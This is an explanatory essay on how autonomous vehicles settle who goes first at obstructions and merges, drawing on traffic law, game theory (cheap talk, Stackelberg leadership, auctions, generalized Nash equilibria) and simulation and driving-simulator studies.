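When an obstruction closes one of two lanes in the same direction, German law requires drivers in the open lane to let vehicles from the blocked lane merge alternately, just before the narrowing. A vehicle's place in the queue then serves the same purpose as the shared clock, and neither lane has permanent priority.

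On steep mountain roads where two vehicles can't easily pass, the treaty generally requires the downhill driver to pull in. This asymmetry is probably correlated with the payoffs, because a driver going uphill would have more trouble starting again. The rule makes an exception if the uphill driver has a lay-by ahead and using it would save one of the drivers from reversing. This exception can save time, but both drivers have to judge the lay-by the same way.

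A law does not automatically create a convention. In the debris game, both cars know that passing is illegal, yet both equilibria remain because Y ranks performance above lawfulness. To conclude that Y will wait, X needs evidence beyond the law itself that blocked cars do wait, whether because they respect the law or because they fear that oncoming cars will accelerate. Once both cars have that evidence, Y will wait, even though it would break the law on an empty road.

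Drivers can still waive their priority. According to the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the Code's rules never give anyone the right of way and only advise people when to give way. The StVO requires drivers to give up priority if the situation demands it, but others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with the driver who is giving way. Without that condition, a polite X might slow down for Y while Y, unsure what X meant, waited.

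### A protocol for a whole road network

*Rules of the Road* builds right of way into the software of every car. It models the road as a grid on which every car moves once in each time step, but the cars make their choices in an order that depends on their positions. The procedure has five main parts:

1. Each car uses a profile of ten ranked rules to choose the action it intends to take.
2. Among cars travelling in the same direction on adjacent lanes, those further ahead choose first. Cars that are level with each other have equal precedence.
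3. A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to any nearby car, level with it or behind it, whose intended action conflicts with the change. It can't send one if the change would be unsafe even with the other car braking as hard as possible.
4. Each car compares its token count with those of the cars it has exchanged requests with. The count is the number of steps since the car last made forward progress, and the highest count wins. ID numbers break ties.
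5. A winner may change lanes if the move also passes a final safety check. A car that received a request and lost has to brake.

Two intended actions conflict if the cars would use the same grid cell, or if the car behind could no longer safely carry out its backup plan of braking as hard as possible until it stops.

The paper proves by induction that if every car starts with a safe backup plan and follows the protocol, no two cars will ever collide. When all the backup plans are safe, the protocol permits only actions that avoid a collision now and leave every car with a safe backup plan for the next step, where the same argument applies. The turn order can't be circular, because it follows the cars' positions along the road.

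Cars that never moved would also be safe, so the paper also proves liveness, meaning that every car eventually reaches its destination. This proof depends on the tokens. A stuck car's token count keeps rising, while the count of a car that makes progress resets to zero, so the stuck car eventually gets priority.

The liveness guarantee also requires sparse traffic, because cars that fill a loop of roads can all end up waiting for the car in front. The total number of cars must be less than *M* − 1, where *M* is the number of grid cells in the smallest loop, excluding intersections. If that loop has 40 cells, the proof covers at most 38 cars in the entire network. This limit is very cautious. Simulations on three maps, with 100 runs of 250 steps each, exceeded it without any collisions or deadlocks. On average, 36 to 77 per cent of the cars had arrived by the end, depending on the map. New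 cars kept entering during the runs, so the others were not necessarily stuck.

The remaining assumptions are demanding. All cars have the same dynamics and follow the same protocol, messages never fail, and coordinated traffic lights control every intersection. There are no pedestrians or cyclists, and no road has more than two lanes in one direction.

Cai presents the protocol as the answer to the ambiguity in the debris game, but the proofs don't cover that game. Cars send requests only to cars with the same heading, and the precedence rules don't rank oncoming cars. The model also assumes that no obstacle lies on a drivable cell. If debris blocked the only lane in one direction, a car following the protocol would never reach its destination, because it obeys the traffic rule against driving in the oncoming lane as long as it has a safe backup plan.

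The token rule could be extended to oncoming cars, and it would often reverse the legal priority. Suppose Y reaches the debris just as a free-flowing line of cars approaches. Y and the first oncoming car both have zero tokens, so the rule breaks the tie by ID number. If Y loses, it waits and gains a token. The next oncoming car has none, so Y passes. Under rule 163 of the Highway Code, Y would have to wait for a gap in the line. Tokens therefore limit how long any one car waits, but every car has to report its count honestly, and a manufacturer could gain priority by making its cars overstate theirs.

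### Hard cases

If debris on both sides of the road leaves a gap that only one car can use at a time, X and Y both have an obstruction on their own side and traffic coming towards them. The rule that the blocked car waits then doesn't determine which car goes first. Read literally, the British, German and treaty rules require both to give way, so both stop.

Human drivers often improvise in such cases. Rated Driving's *Passing Parked Cars*, a page of advice for British motorists, describes an informal rule that once one driver has begun to pass, the other should give way. This helps only if one driver clearly starts first. For identical cars, programmers need a list of tie-breakers that ends with one that can't tie, such as a unique ID number.

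Simultaneous arrival causes similar trouble for any rule that gives priority to whoever arrives first. Priority from the right, which the *Convention on Road Traffic* prescribes for many junctions in countries that drive on the right, doesn't depend on arrival times. When two cars approach on crossing roads, only one has the other on its right, so only that one has to give way. But when four cars arrive at a crossroads from four directions, each has another on its right, so all four must wait. The rule also fails for two cars at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, because neither is on the other's right and so neither has priority. Ranking the cars by ID number would work in both places, because one car would always rank first.

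A clear rule can also fail when the cars measure the distance between them differently. Suppose manufacturers agree that a blocked car may pass if the oncoming car is more than 100 metres away, and must otherwise wait. Y, the blocked car, measures the distance as 101 metres, while X measures it as 99. Y passes and X accelerates, although both are following the rule. More accurate sensors would make this rarer, but two readings can always fall on different sides of a sharp limit.

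A buffer can prevent the crash. If neither car's error exceeds 2 metres, Y could pass only when it measures more than 102 metres, and X could accelerate only when it measures less than 98. Whenever Y passes, the true distance is more than 100 metres, so X measures more than 98 and keeps its speed. But when the distance is close to 100 metres, the cars may end up at Move/Stay, where Y waits although it could have passed.

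Visitors create a different problem because they may correctly follow their own convention in a place that uses another. In Britain, when two oncoming drivers both want to turn right at a crossroads, the Highway Code allows them to turn in front of each other or behind each other. It describes turning behind as generally safer, though the road layout or the other car's position can determine the choice. The equivalent case in Germany, where traffic drives on the right, is two oncoming drivers who both want to turn left. The StVO requires them to turn in front of each other unless the traffic or the junction makes this impractical. A visiting driver who follows the British preference would continue forward to turn behind the local car, and could hit it as it turned in front.

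A self-driving car can avoid this by loading the local rules when it crosses a border. It has to do so anyway, because the treaty lets each country choose which side of the road to use. Private conventions are harder to handle, because cars from different manufacturers meet on the same road. Suppose Y's manufacturer uses tokens for oncoming traffic and X's manufacturer relies on blocked cars obeying the law. Y passes because it has been waiting for several seconds, while X accelerates because it expects Y to wait. Either convention would have been safe if both cars had used it. The safety proof in *Rules of the Road* also applies only when every car follows the protocol.

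## Announcing an action and moving first

A convention helps only if both cars already share it. Cars from manufacturers with different conventions could instead tell each other what they are about to do, which Phan-Minh and colleagues list among the easiest ways to resolve the stand-off at the debris. If Y announces "I will pass" and X believes it, X keeps its speed and Y gets round safely. But Y can send that message whether or not it is true, so X needs a reason to believe it.

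### When an announcement is credible

Economists call messages like this cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define them as costless messages that bind nobody and cannot be verified by the listener. They do not change the payoff table, but they may change what the listener expects.

One test of a message's credibility is whether it is self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. Y's message "I will pass" meets this test. If X believes it, X keeps its speed to avoid a crash, and Y then gets 6 by passing but only 3 by staying. X's message "I will accelerate" also meets the test. If Y believes it, Y stays, and accelerating then gives X 7 instead of 6.

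Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this is not enough. A credible message should also be self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Here is what Y gets, depending on its real plan and on which message X believes:

| Y's real plan | X believes "I will pass" and moves | X believes "I will stay" and accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 6 | 0 |
| **Stay** | 3 | 3 |

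If Y plans to pass, it has a strong reason to let X know. If Y plans to stay, it gets 3 whatever X believes, so it neither gains nor loses by falsely announcing "I will pass". That announcement therefore only just meets Aumann's test. The same is true of "I will accelerate", because an X that plans to keep its speed gets 6 whatever Y believes.

A small change in the specifications can determine whether the cars can rely on each other's announcements. Under the comfort rule considered earlier, a waiting Y prefers that X not rush past, so it would announce that it is passing even when it isn't. Under the courtesy rule, a waiting Y prefers that X get ahead, so it would announce truthfully that it is waiting.

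"I will stay" is safer to believe, since a Y that meant to pass would be inviting a crash by sending it.

Aumann's example was a stag hunt. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, but a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also like the other to believe it, because that raises her payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that the message conveys nothing. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would help anyway, and the experimental evidence supports them. Charness (1998) tested a game of this kind in which only one player sent messages. When senders chose the message before the action, a message proposing the efficient action led to that action 94 per cent of the time.

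A more basic problem is that ignoring messages is always consistent with rationality. If Y expects X to ignore its messages, Y might as well send noise, and X is then right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd for people who share a language. Cars share a language only if their manufacturers agree on what each message means, though this requires less agreement than a convention for every kind of encounter.

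### When both cars speak

Suppose Y sends "I will pass" just as X sends "I will accelerate". Either message would have been credible alone, but if both cars do what they announced, they will crash. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way. The cars now have to decide which of them should withdraw its message, which is the same coordination problem they started with.

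Both cars can prevent a crash by being cautious whenever their announcements don't fit together, but then neither has a reason to give way. If Y insists on passing, X gets 6 whether it insists too or backs down. If X insists on accelerating, Y gets 3 either way. Insisting is better against a car that backs down, so both cars may as well insist, and they end up at Move/Stay.

More rounds of messages don't guarantee much either. Rabin showed in 1994 that with enough rounds, every plausible equilibrium gives each player at least its payoff in the other's favourite equilibrium, since a player can always give up and let the other choose. This guarantee is valuable in the battle of the sexes, where neither player has a safe option. In the debris example, it gives X at least 6 and Y at least 3, but they can get those payoffs without talking by being cautious.

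Simultaneous messages can also work as a coin toss. Each car sends "odd" or "even", and the cars play Move/Pass if the words match and Accelerate/Stay if they don't. As long as one car picks its word at random, the other can't influence the odds. This gives the same even split as a shared clock, without needing one. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would do this, because each would argue for their own preferred outcome instead, but programmers could require it. The messages would have to be simultaneous, because a car that received the other's word first could choose the outcome.

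Experiments with people suggest that one speaker is often better than two. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found that one-way messages resolved the coordination problem most effectively. Two-way messages caused more conflict, although one round was still better than silence and three rounds were better than one. Two-way messages work well when the players agree on which equilibrium is best and only need reassurance. *Communication in coordination games* reports that two-way messages always led to the equilibrium that was better for both players in games where one action was less risky, as in the stag hunt.

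Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied messages about payoffs instead of intentions. Two players had to choose the same option. A player got 1 for matching on their own favourite and either 0.65 or 0.9 for matching on the other's, with a 40 per cent chance of 0.9. Each player knew only their own value, and either one or both reported it before the players chose.

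About 80 per cent of the reports were true. Total payoffs were highest when one player reported, lower when both did, and lowest when neither did. When both players report truthfully but have the same value, they still have no way to choose between the actions. In theory they then randomise and fail to match about half the time. Over all cases, they average 0.67 each. With a single truthful report, the players can always match by choosing the sender's favourite if the sender's value is 0.65 and the other player's favourite if it is 0.9. This gives an average of about 0.9.

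The one-way result depended on senders being honest against their own interests. A selfish sender with a value of 0.9 would report 0.65 to get the outcome it prefers. People often report honestly anyway, but a car that maximises its own utility would misreport unless its designers made honesty part of its specification.

### Commitment and the leader's advantage

Besides announcing an action, a car can commit to one by making it hard to reverse and letting the other car see this in time to respond. Game theorists analyse such cases with the leader-follower, or Stackelberg, solution. The leader acts first, choosing its action with the follower's best response in mind, and the follower then makes that response.

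| Leader | Leader's action | Follower's best response | Payoffs (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | Move | Pass | 6, 6 |
| **X** | Accelerate | Stay | 7, 3 |
| **Y** | Stay | Accelerate | 7, 3 |
| **Y** | Pass | Move | 6, 6 |

If X leads, it accelerates, because that gives it a utility of 7 rather than 6. If Y leads, it passes, because that gives it 6 rather than 3 (or 5, after the correction). Each order of moves therefore leads to a single equilibrium, but the two equilibria differ, and each car prefers to lead. If both act as leaders, X accelerates, Y passes and they crash. If both wait for the other to act first, they lose time without gaining anything.

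A car that puts safety first also finds it hard to commit. Suppose X starts to accelerate. Y knows that if it pulls out while X can still brake, X will brake. X is committed only once it can no longer stop in time, and by then the safety of both cars depends on Y having noticed X's acceleration. Leadership therefore tends to go to vehicles that take longer to stop, which is a poor way to allocate priority.

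A manufacturer could commit in advance by announcing that its cars always accelerate past blocked ones. Other cars would learn to wait for them. But if another manufacturer announced that its cars never wait when blocked, cars from the two fleets would crash whenever they met in this situation.

### Letting the car in front lead

On a racetrack, the cars' positions can determine which one leads. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, studied two simulated miniature cars that repeatedly choose from a finite set of trajectories. A car's payoff is its progress along the track, with penalties for a collision or for leaving the track. In one of their examples, each car can drive straight on or swing to the left, and they collide if both drive straight on. The payoff of the car in front comes first:

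| | Car behind swings left | Car behind drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Car in front swings left** | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| **Car in front drives straight** | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the debris game, with swinging left as the cautious action and driving straight as the bold one. Liniger and Lygeros point out that the cars collide if each assumes that both will play the equilibrium it prefers.

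Their solution is a rule that the cars accept before the race. When there are several equilibria, the cars play the one with the highest payoff for the car that is ahead. Here that car drives straight and the other swings left. Liniger and Lygeros proved that this rule gives the same result as the Stackelberg solution whenever the leader's best trajectory leaves the follower a safe response. The cars can then find the equilibrium quickly by choosing the leader's best trajectory and then the follower's best response to it.

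They compared three versions of the game from 500 random starting positions, with 40 seconds of racing each time:

| Version | Overtaking manoeuvres | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the follower avoids collisions** | 113 | 0.54% |
| **Both cars avoid collisions** | 857 | 0.46% |
| **Both avoid collisions and get a bonus for being ahead** | 414 | 0.53% |

The first two versions have the same solution except when the leader's favourite trajectory would leave the follower no safe response. In those cases, a leader that takes collisions into account makes room, which lets the other car overtake far more often. Some collisions happened because the controller that steered each car along its trajectory ignored the other car, rather than because of a bad choice of trajectory.

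Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, object to leader-follower models of ordinary driving. If each car's costs depend only on its own motion, and the leader fixes its whole trajectory at the start, the leader can leave collision avoidance entirely to the follower. They consider this too aggressive for the leader or too passive for the follower. The racing results give the objection some support, since the version with the inconsiderate leader had the most collisions, by a small margin. Le Cleac'h and colleagues compute Nash equilibria instead, which treat the cars alike but again require a choice between equilibria.

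The racing rule, which gives the leader its preferred outcome, also requires one car to be in front. X and Y are facing each other, so neither is ahead, and they would first need another rule to decide which one is the leader.

### Paying for the preferred equilibrium

If neither car has a natural claim to lead, the one that cares more could pay the other to give way. Im, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction*, developed a procedure in which self-interested agents do this without revealing their costs. They trade units of an asset that they all value, such as carbon credits:

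1. The agents start with a shared list of options, which could be the equilibria of a game, and take turns in a fixed order.
2. On its turn, an agent broadcasts the option that currently gives it the highest profit. Its profit is the value of the units it would receive under that option, minus the value of those it would pay and its own cost.
3. Choosing an option adds to what the agent will pay the others if that option wins. With two agents, the net addition is one trading unit.
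4. If the same situation recurs with the same agent to play, the auction has entered a loop, and the trading unit shrinks by a fixed factor.
5. The auction ends when each agent is almost indifferent between the options still in the loop. The option that most agents last chose wins, and they settle the payments once.

Im and colleagues give an example with two agents, here called A and B. Option 1 costs A 10 and B 7, and option 2 costs A 4 and B 9. A unit of the asset is worth 0.8 to A and 1.2 to B.

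| Turn | Agent | Profit from option 1 | Profit from option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A | −10 | −4 | 2 |
| **2** | B | −7 | −7.8 | 1 |
| **3** | A | −9.2 | −4.8 | 2 |
| **4** | B | −8.2 | −6.6 | 2 |
| **5** | A | −9.2 | −4.8 | 2 |

A's first choice raises B's profit for option 2 from −9 to −7.8, which isn't quite enough to make B switch. A's second choice raises it enough, and B switches to option 2. Turn 5 repeats the situation at turn 3, both agents now want option 2, and the auction ends with A compensating B.

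The auction compares the agents by how much they would pay. A would pay up to 6/0.8 = 7.5 units for its favourite, and B only 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7. As with risk dominance, rescaling A's utilities doesn't affect the result, because it also rescales what a unit is worth to A. But the rules in X's and Y's specifications don't determine how many credits a faster trip is worth. If a credit were worth one point of utility to each car, Y would outbid X by 3 to 1 with the published payoffs, and they would tie after the correction.

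Im and colleagues proved that the auction always ends after finitely many steps. For a trading unit of a given size, there are only finitely many situations, so one must eventually recur. Profits within a loop differ by at most an amount proportional to the trading unit, so the differences fall below any tolerance as the unit shrinks.

In 1,000 simulations of the auction, four aircraft had to agree on one of 24 arrival orders at a waypoint. Agreement took a median of 53 steps and at most 380. The aircraft broadcast once a second, so the slowest negotiation would have lasted 6 minutes and 20 seconds. In the median case, the chosen order had the lowest possible total cost, and in the worst case its total cost was 20.3 per cent above that minimum. Stopping after the fifth step raised the median excess cost from zero to 182.7 per cent.

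Two cars with two options should need fewer steps, as in the example, but they may have only a few seconds. They would also need a reliable broadcast channel, an agreed turn order and a way to enforce payment afterwards. In the aircraft simulations, a central coordinator supplied the list of safe options. Im and colleagues assume that each agent does what is best for it at the current step, without planning ahead, so they don't address whether an agent could profit by feigning interest in an option to attract larger offers. The turn order can also change which option is chosen, and they suggest rotating or randomising who starts.

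### When communication is worth its cost

Messages take time and bandwidth, so it may be better for vehicles not to negotiate throughout an encounter. In *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, Probine, Low and colleagues (2026) offer a method for choosing the moments when coordination matters most. The method applies to teams whose members share a known objective but may still settle into a poor equilibrium because each member considers only changes to its own plan.

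In their simplest example, two robots start at the same point on a line and want to be apart without moving far. If they move to positions *x* and *y*, their shared cost is

0.5(*x*² + *y*²) + exp(−((*x* − *y*)/1.5)²).

The first part of the cost is the effort of moving, and the second is a penalty for being close together. If both robots stay at zero, the cost is 1. Neither can lower it by moving a little on its own, because the added effort outweighs the reduction in the penalty. If they move equally far in opposite directions, they can lower it to 0.886.

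At zero, the curvature of the cost function is about +0.11 when one robot moves alone, so the cost rises, but about −0.78 when both move equally in opposite directions, so the cost falls. Probine and colleagues call a plan coordinated if it passes the test for both individual and joint changes.

For plans that unfold over time, they apply the test to one interval at a time:

1. A solver starts from many random points and collects plans at which the cost is level in every direction.
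2. The method keeps the plans that pass the curvature test for each robot separately. It then checks, for each interval, whether joint changes during that interval could lower the cost.
3. For each interval, it averages the cost of the plans that pass this joint test. This is the cost the team can expect if it coordinates then.
4. It chooses how likely the team should be to coordinate on each interval, weighing the expected cost against the price of communication. The price rises with the length of the interval and with the square of the change from the team's usual probability of being in contact.

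With six time steps, the method found a bad plan in which the robots needlessly swap places. Coordinating on steps 4 and 5 was enough to rule it out, so the method favoured short intervals that contained both. With ten steps there were more kinds of bad plan, including one where the robots swap places twice, and the best solution put a high probability on coordinating from step 3 to step 8.

These are small tests, with two robots on a line and smooth costs, and the random search may miss some plans. The larger obstacle is that X and Y have no shared objective. The method would suit a fleet from one manufacturer better, but Probine and colleagues assume that the robots always end up in the same equilibrium, even when they don't communicate. A plan that sends the first robot left and the second right is as good as the reverse. If the robots followed different plans, both would go the same way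 and stay together, and the method doesn't include that possibility when it calculates what communication is worth.

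## Passing and merging in continuous motion

In the debris game, each car has two actions, but a real car can vary its speed and steering continuously. X could accelerate only a little, or start to accelerate and then brake. Planning software therefore usually chooses a whole trajectory, meaning the car's position at each moment over the next few seconds. The ambiguity remains even with these extra options. A merge can have more equilibria than the debris game, and the cars may have no cautious action to fall back on.

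### Games played with trajectories

In a dynamic game, the players' choices change a shared situation over time. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each vehicle's state is its position, heading, speed and steering angle. Each vehicle controls its acceleration and how quickly its steering angle changes, and equations of motion determine how these controls change its state. Each vehicle also accumulates a cost along its trajectory, for example from travel time and from driving close to others. A lower cost is better for a vehicle, just as a higher utility was better for a player in the debris game.

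In a Nash equilibrium, each vehicle's trajectory is a best response to the others. A local Nash equilibrium requires only that no vehicle can raise its utility by changing its trajectory slightly. A car behind a slow lorry may gain nothing by moving half a metre to the left, though it would gain a lot by overtaking. Staying behind is then a local equilibrium but not a global one.

The distinction matters because many fast planners start from a guess and improve it in small steps. The solver of Le Cleac'h and colleagues, for example, guarantees only a local solution. In a narrow overtaking problem from Engle and colleagues, a local solver that starts with the car behind leaves it there, while a search over all the options finds an equilibrium in which the car overtakes.

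Designers can assign collisions a large cost or forbid them. If they forbid them, the trajectories open to each car depend on the other car's choice. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, write this shared constraint as *h*(*s*ᵥ, *s*ₒ) ≤ 0, where *s*ᵥ is the self-driving car's trajectory and *s*ₒ is the other driver's. A pair of trajectories is a generalized Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the constraint and neither car can lower its cost by switching to another trajectory that also satisfies it while the other car's trajectory stays fixed.

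### A merge in numbers

Suppose cars A and B are each 60 m from the point where their two lanes merge into one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the cars are modeled as points, and each chooses one constant speed between 10 and 20 m/s. The first car must be at least 10 m past the merge point when the second reaches it.

If B holds 15 m/s, it reaches the merge point after 4 seconds. To merge in front, A must cover 70 m in that time, which requires at least 17.5 m/s. To merge behind, A must not reach the merge point until B has covered 70 m, which takes B 4.67 seconds, so A can go at most about 12.9 m/s. In general, the car in front must be at least 7/6 times as fast as the car behind.

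The safe pairs of speeds therefore form two separate regions, one with A in front and one with B in front. Changing the speeds gradually from one region to the other would require passing through a pair of equal speeds, at which the cars collide. Similarly, no gradual change to more detailed trajectories can turn "A first" into "B first" without passing through a collision. The same is true of two cars passing each other on the left or on the right. Trajectories separated in this way belong to different homotopy classes. Each class can contain its own equilibrium, and a solver that works in small steps tends to stay in the class where it started.

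Suppose each car in the merge chooses its speed to minimize the squared difference from 15 m/s. If A goes first at 15 m/s and B follows at 12.86 m/s, A has no reason to change. B can go faster without breaking the 10 m rule only by merging ahead of A at 17.5 m/s, which is further from 15 m/s than 12.86 m/s is. This is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which A drives at its preferred speed and B drives slower than it prefers.

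It is not the only equilibrium with A in front. Here are three pairs of speeds that leave exactly the required gap:

| How the cars share the adjustment | A, in front | B, behind |
|---|---|---|
| **B does all of it** | 15.00 m/s | 12.86 m/s |
| **The total cost is lowest** | 16.06 m/s | 13.76 m/s |
| **A does as much as it will accept** | 17.29 m/s | 14.82 m/s |

Every pair of speeds between the first row and the last that leaves exactly 10 m is also an equilibrium. A would gain by slowing down and B by speeding up, but the shared constraint prevents both changes. Neither gains by moving further from 15 m/s. The constraint gives only one equation for the two speeds, so it leaves a continuous range of equilibria. The same range exists with B in front.

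The range ends at the last row because, if B drove any faster, A would rather merge behind it. At 17.5 and 15 m/s, for example, A is 2.5 m/s from its preferred speed and could cut this to 2.14 m/s by merging behind B. That pair is still a local equilibrium, because A gains only by making a large change.

If the cars already agreed that A goes first, a shared rule to minimise total cost would select the middle row. The rule wouldn't settle which car goes first, because the mirror image of that row has the same total. Replacing the strict 10 m rule with a penalty on each car for driving too close would usually reduce each range to a single pair of speeds, but the cars would still have to choose between the two orders.

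### Three ways to miss the gap

The merge can also produce an equilibrium mismatch, in which the cars follow different equilibria, as in the crash at the debris. Each car prefers the equilibrium where it goes first at 15 m/s and the other does all the adjusting. If each follows the equilibrium it prefers, both drive at 15 m/s and reach the merge point together after 4 seconds.

If each car expects the other to go first at 15 m/s, both slow to 12.86 m/s and still collide about two thirds of a second later. In the debris example, by contrast, two cautious cars lost time but stayed safe.

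The cars can also fail after agreeing on the order. Suppose both know that A goes first, but A follows the first row of the table and B follows the last. A then drives at 15 m/s and B at 14.82 m/s. When B reaches the merge point, A is only 0.7 m past it, less than a car length. If A instead follows the last row and B the first, A drives at 17.29 m/s and B at 12.86 m/s, and they merge with a gap of more than 20 m. This is safe, but both have changed speed more than they needed to.

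A car that doesn't know the other's speed can't find a speed that is safe in every case:

| A's speed | B's speeds that leave too small a gap |
|---|---|
| **10 m/s** | 10 to 11.7 m/s |
| **15 m/s** | 12.9 to 17.5 m/s |
| **20 m/s** | 17.1 to 20 m/s |

If B's speed were equally likely to be anything from 10 to 20 m/s, A would do best to choose 10 m/s, which leaves too small a gap only about 17 per cent of the time. But B could reason in the same way, and if both choose 10 m/s, they will collide. Neither car has a safe action in this example because the cars can't go below 10 m/s. A car that could stop before the merge point would have a safe action, though it might then have to join fast traffic from a standstill.

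### What happened when planners disagreed

Engle and colleagues tested equilibrium mismatch in simulation. Their planner gives each robot a large network of one-second manoeuvres and uses two searches. The outer search combines the robots' manoeuvres into joint trajectories, starting with those that score best on a shared objective. The inner search holds the other robots' paths fixed while it checks each robot in turn, and discards the joint trajectory if it finds a path that is better for that robot. It considers only paths that end in the same state after the same number of steps. This makes the check more lenient than the definition of equilibrium, because it can keep an outcome that a robot would abandon to end up somewhere else.

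The shared objective is a weighted sum of the robots' costs, and the weights determine which robot gets priority. At a simulated four-way intersection, robot 1 crossed first when its weight was at least one half, and robot 2 crossed first otherwise. In a three-lane merge, Engle and colleagues obtained four distinct behaviours, ranging from aggressive to over-cautious, by changing the weights and the penalty for closeness.

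This works if every robot uses the same weights. In the mismatch test, the robots followed trajectories from different equilibria, and most cases ended in a collision. Those robots planned once and did not observe each other while driving, so Engle and colleagues also tried a version in which each robot observed the others and replanned at every step, still choosing the equilibrium that was best for itself. The robots collided in almost all the scenarios, including the three-lane merge and an overtaking manoeuvre against oncoming traffic. They avoided collisions only in rare cases where the interaction was simple, such as when they started far apart on a racetrack. Engle and colleagues give no counts, so the results show that mismatch is dangerous in these scenarios but not how often it causes a crash.

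The merge shows one way that replanning can help so little. Suppose both cars are driving at 15 m/s, with each planner assuming that the other car will slow down. For the first 2.7 seconds, until the cars are 20 m from the merge point, either could still leave enough of a gap by slowing to 10 m/s at once. A planner that always picks its preferred equilibrium therefore keeps its car's speed constant, because the other car still has time to yield. After that, slowing to 10 m/s is no longer enough, and the car that merges first has to speed up as well. Each planner now prefers the plan in which its own car accelerates and the other brakes, so both cars accelerate. New observations correct each planner's estimate of the other car's position, but the planner keeps making the same assumption about who will yield.

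Engle and colleagues suggest that equilibrium mismatch could explain some accidents between human drivers. They cite a US report in which failing to judge another driver's path or speed contributed to at least 13 per cent of accidents, and British figures in which it contributed to 11 per cent of fatal accidents. These categories include drivers who misjudged a speed, so the figures don't show how many drivers judged the other car's motion correctly but expected the wrong person to yield.

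A mismatch can do less harm when the players' interests are opposed. Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, simulated one drone chasing another in a circular area. Each drone had a limited field of view and its own planner. In one failure, the pursuer's planner found an equilibrium in which the evader turned right at the boundary, while the evader's planner found one in which it turned left. This hurt the pursuer most, because it chased the evader in the wrong direction.

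The drones' game is nearly zero-sum, so one player's gain is roughly the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, global equilibria are interchangeable in Nash's sense, so the players can take their strategies from different equilibria without harm. But these planners may find equilibria that are only local, which aren't guaranteed to be interchangeable.

Krusniak and colleagues reduced the problem by having each planner solve the game several times and keep several solutions. A drone acted on the first solution but used all of them to predict where its opponent might be, then gave more weight to the predictions that matched its observations. In games of 100 steps, each drone performed better when its planner solved the game more times. However, each calculation step took about 0.085 seconds per player, and the main experiments allowed up to 100 of these steps per plan, so a single plan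 could take twice as long as the cars have before they reach the merge point.

### How pairs of human drivers settled who went first

People merge all the time without computing equilibria. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) studied how people do this by giving nine pairs of volunteers a task much like the example. Each driver saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled one with an accelerator and a brake. The cars followed their roads automatically, and the roads joined at a single point. The drivers couldn't see or hear each other, and the experimenters told them that neither had right of way.

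Drivers were instructed to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the initial speed, and after a collision both drivers had to wait 20 seconds. Each trial began in a tunnel, where the drivers could watch both cars but could not control them until both had left the tunnel. The journal version, *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2024), reports that they then had 4.9 seconds on average to reach the merge point.

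Siebinga and colleagues varied the cars' starting positions and speeds to create 11 conditions, all of which would end in a collision if neither driver acted. Each pair drove each condition 10 times, for 990 trials in total. In the neutral condition, the cars had equal speeds and would arrive together. In the others, one car was up to 0.8 m/s faster, would arrive up to 4 m ahead, or both.

Only 28 trials, just under 3 per cent, ended in a collision. In the neutral condition, the two drivers went first about equally often. In five of the ten other conditions, the same driver went first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. A sixth condition had a single exception, and in the remaining four, one driver went first in a large majority of trials.

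Drivers on course to reach the merge point ahead of the other car usually went first. When both cars were due to arrive at the same moment, the slower one usually went first. A slower car has to be closer to the merge point to arrive at the same time, so the other driver sees it in front during the approach.

The drivers therefore used the cars' positions and speeds to settle who went first, much as drivers use the layout of a road under a right-of-way rule. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that differences in drivers' preferences matter only when neither car has a clear advantage. For most of the starting positions they tested, knowing how strongly a driver disliked slowing down would have helped little in predicting who would go first.

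The drivers also seemed to agree on who would go first before they gained control of their vehicles. In most trials without a collision, the driver who went first began by accelerating and the other by braking. Even in the neutral condition, many drivers accelerated or braked as soon as they gained control.

Symmetry made the task harder. The neutral condition had the longest median time before the cars were off their collision course. It also had the most collisions, 5 in 90 trials, but the other conditions had between 1 and 4, so the difference could be due to chance. In a statistical model fitted to all the conditions, two drivers with equal speeds and no difference in arrival needed about 1.6 seconds to resolve the conflict. This time fell by a quarter of a second for each metre by which the car that eventually went first was already due to arrive ahead.

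These results may overstate how well strangers coordinate. The same two people met 110 times, and most pairs knew each other beforehand, so they could have learned each other's habits. The view from above made speeds easier to judge than from a driver's seat. On a real motorway, right of way also matters.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) report in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* that the left driver in pair 3 did most of the adjusting while the right driver barely changed speed. In other pairs, both drivers contributed about equally. This resembles the range of equilibria in the merge, where the same order is compatible with many divisions of the effort. The drivers didn't settle on one precise gap, however, and pair 3's gaps ranged from 0 to 9 m in a single condition.

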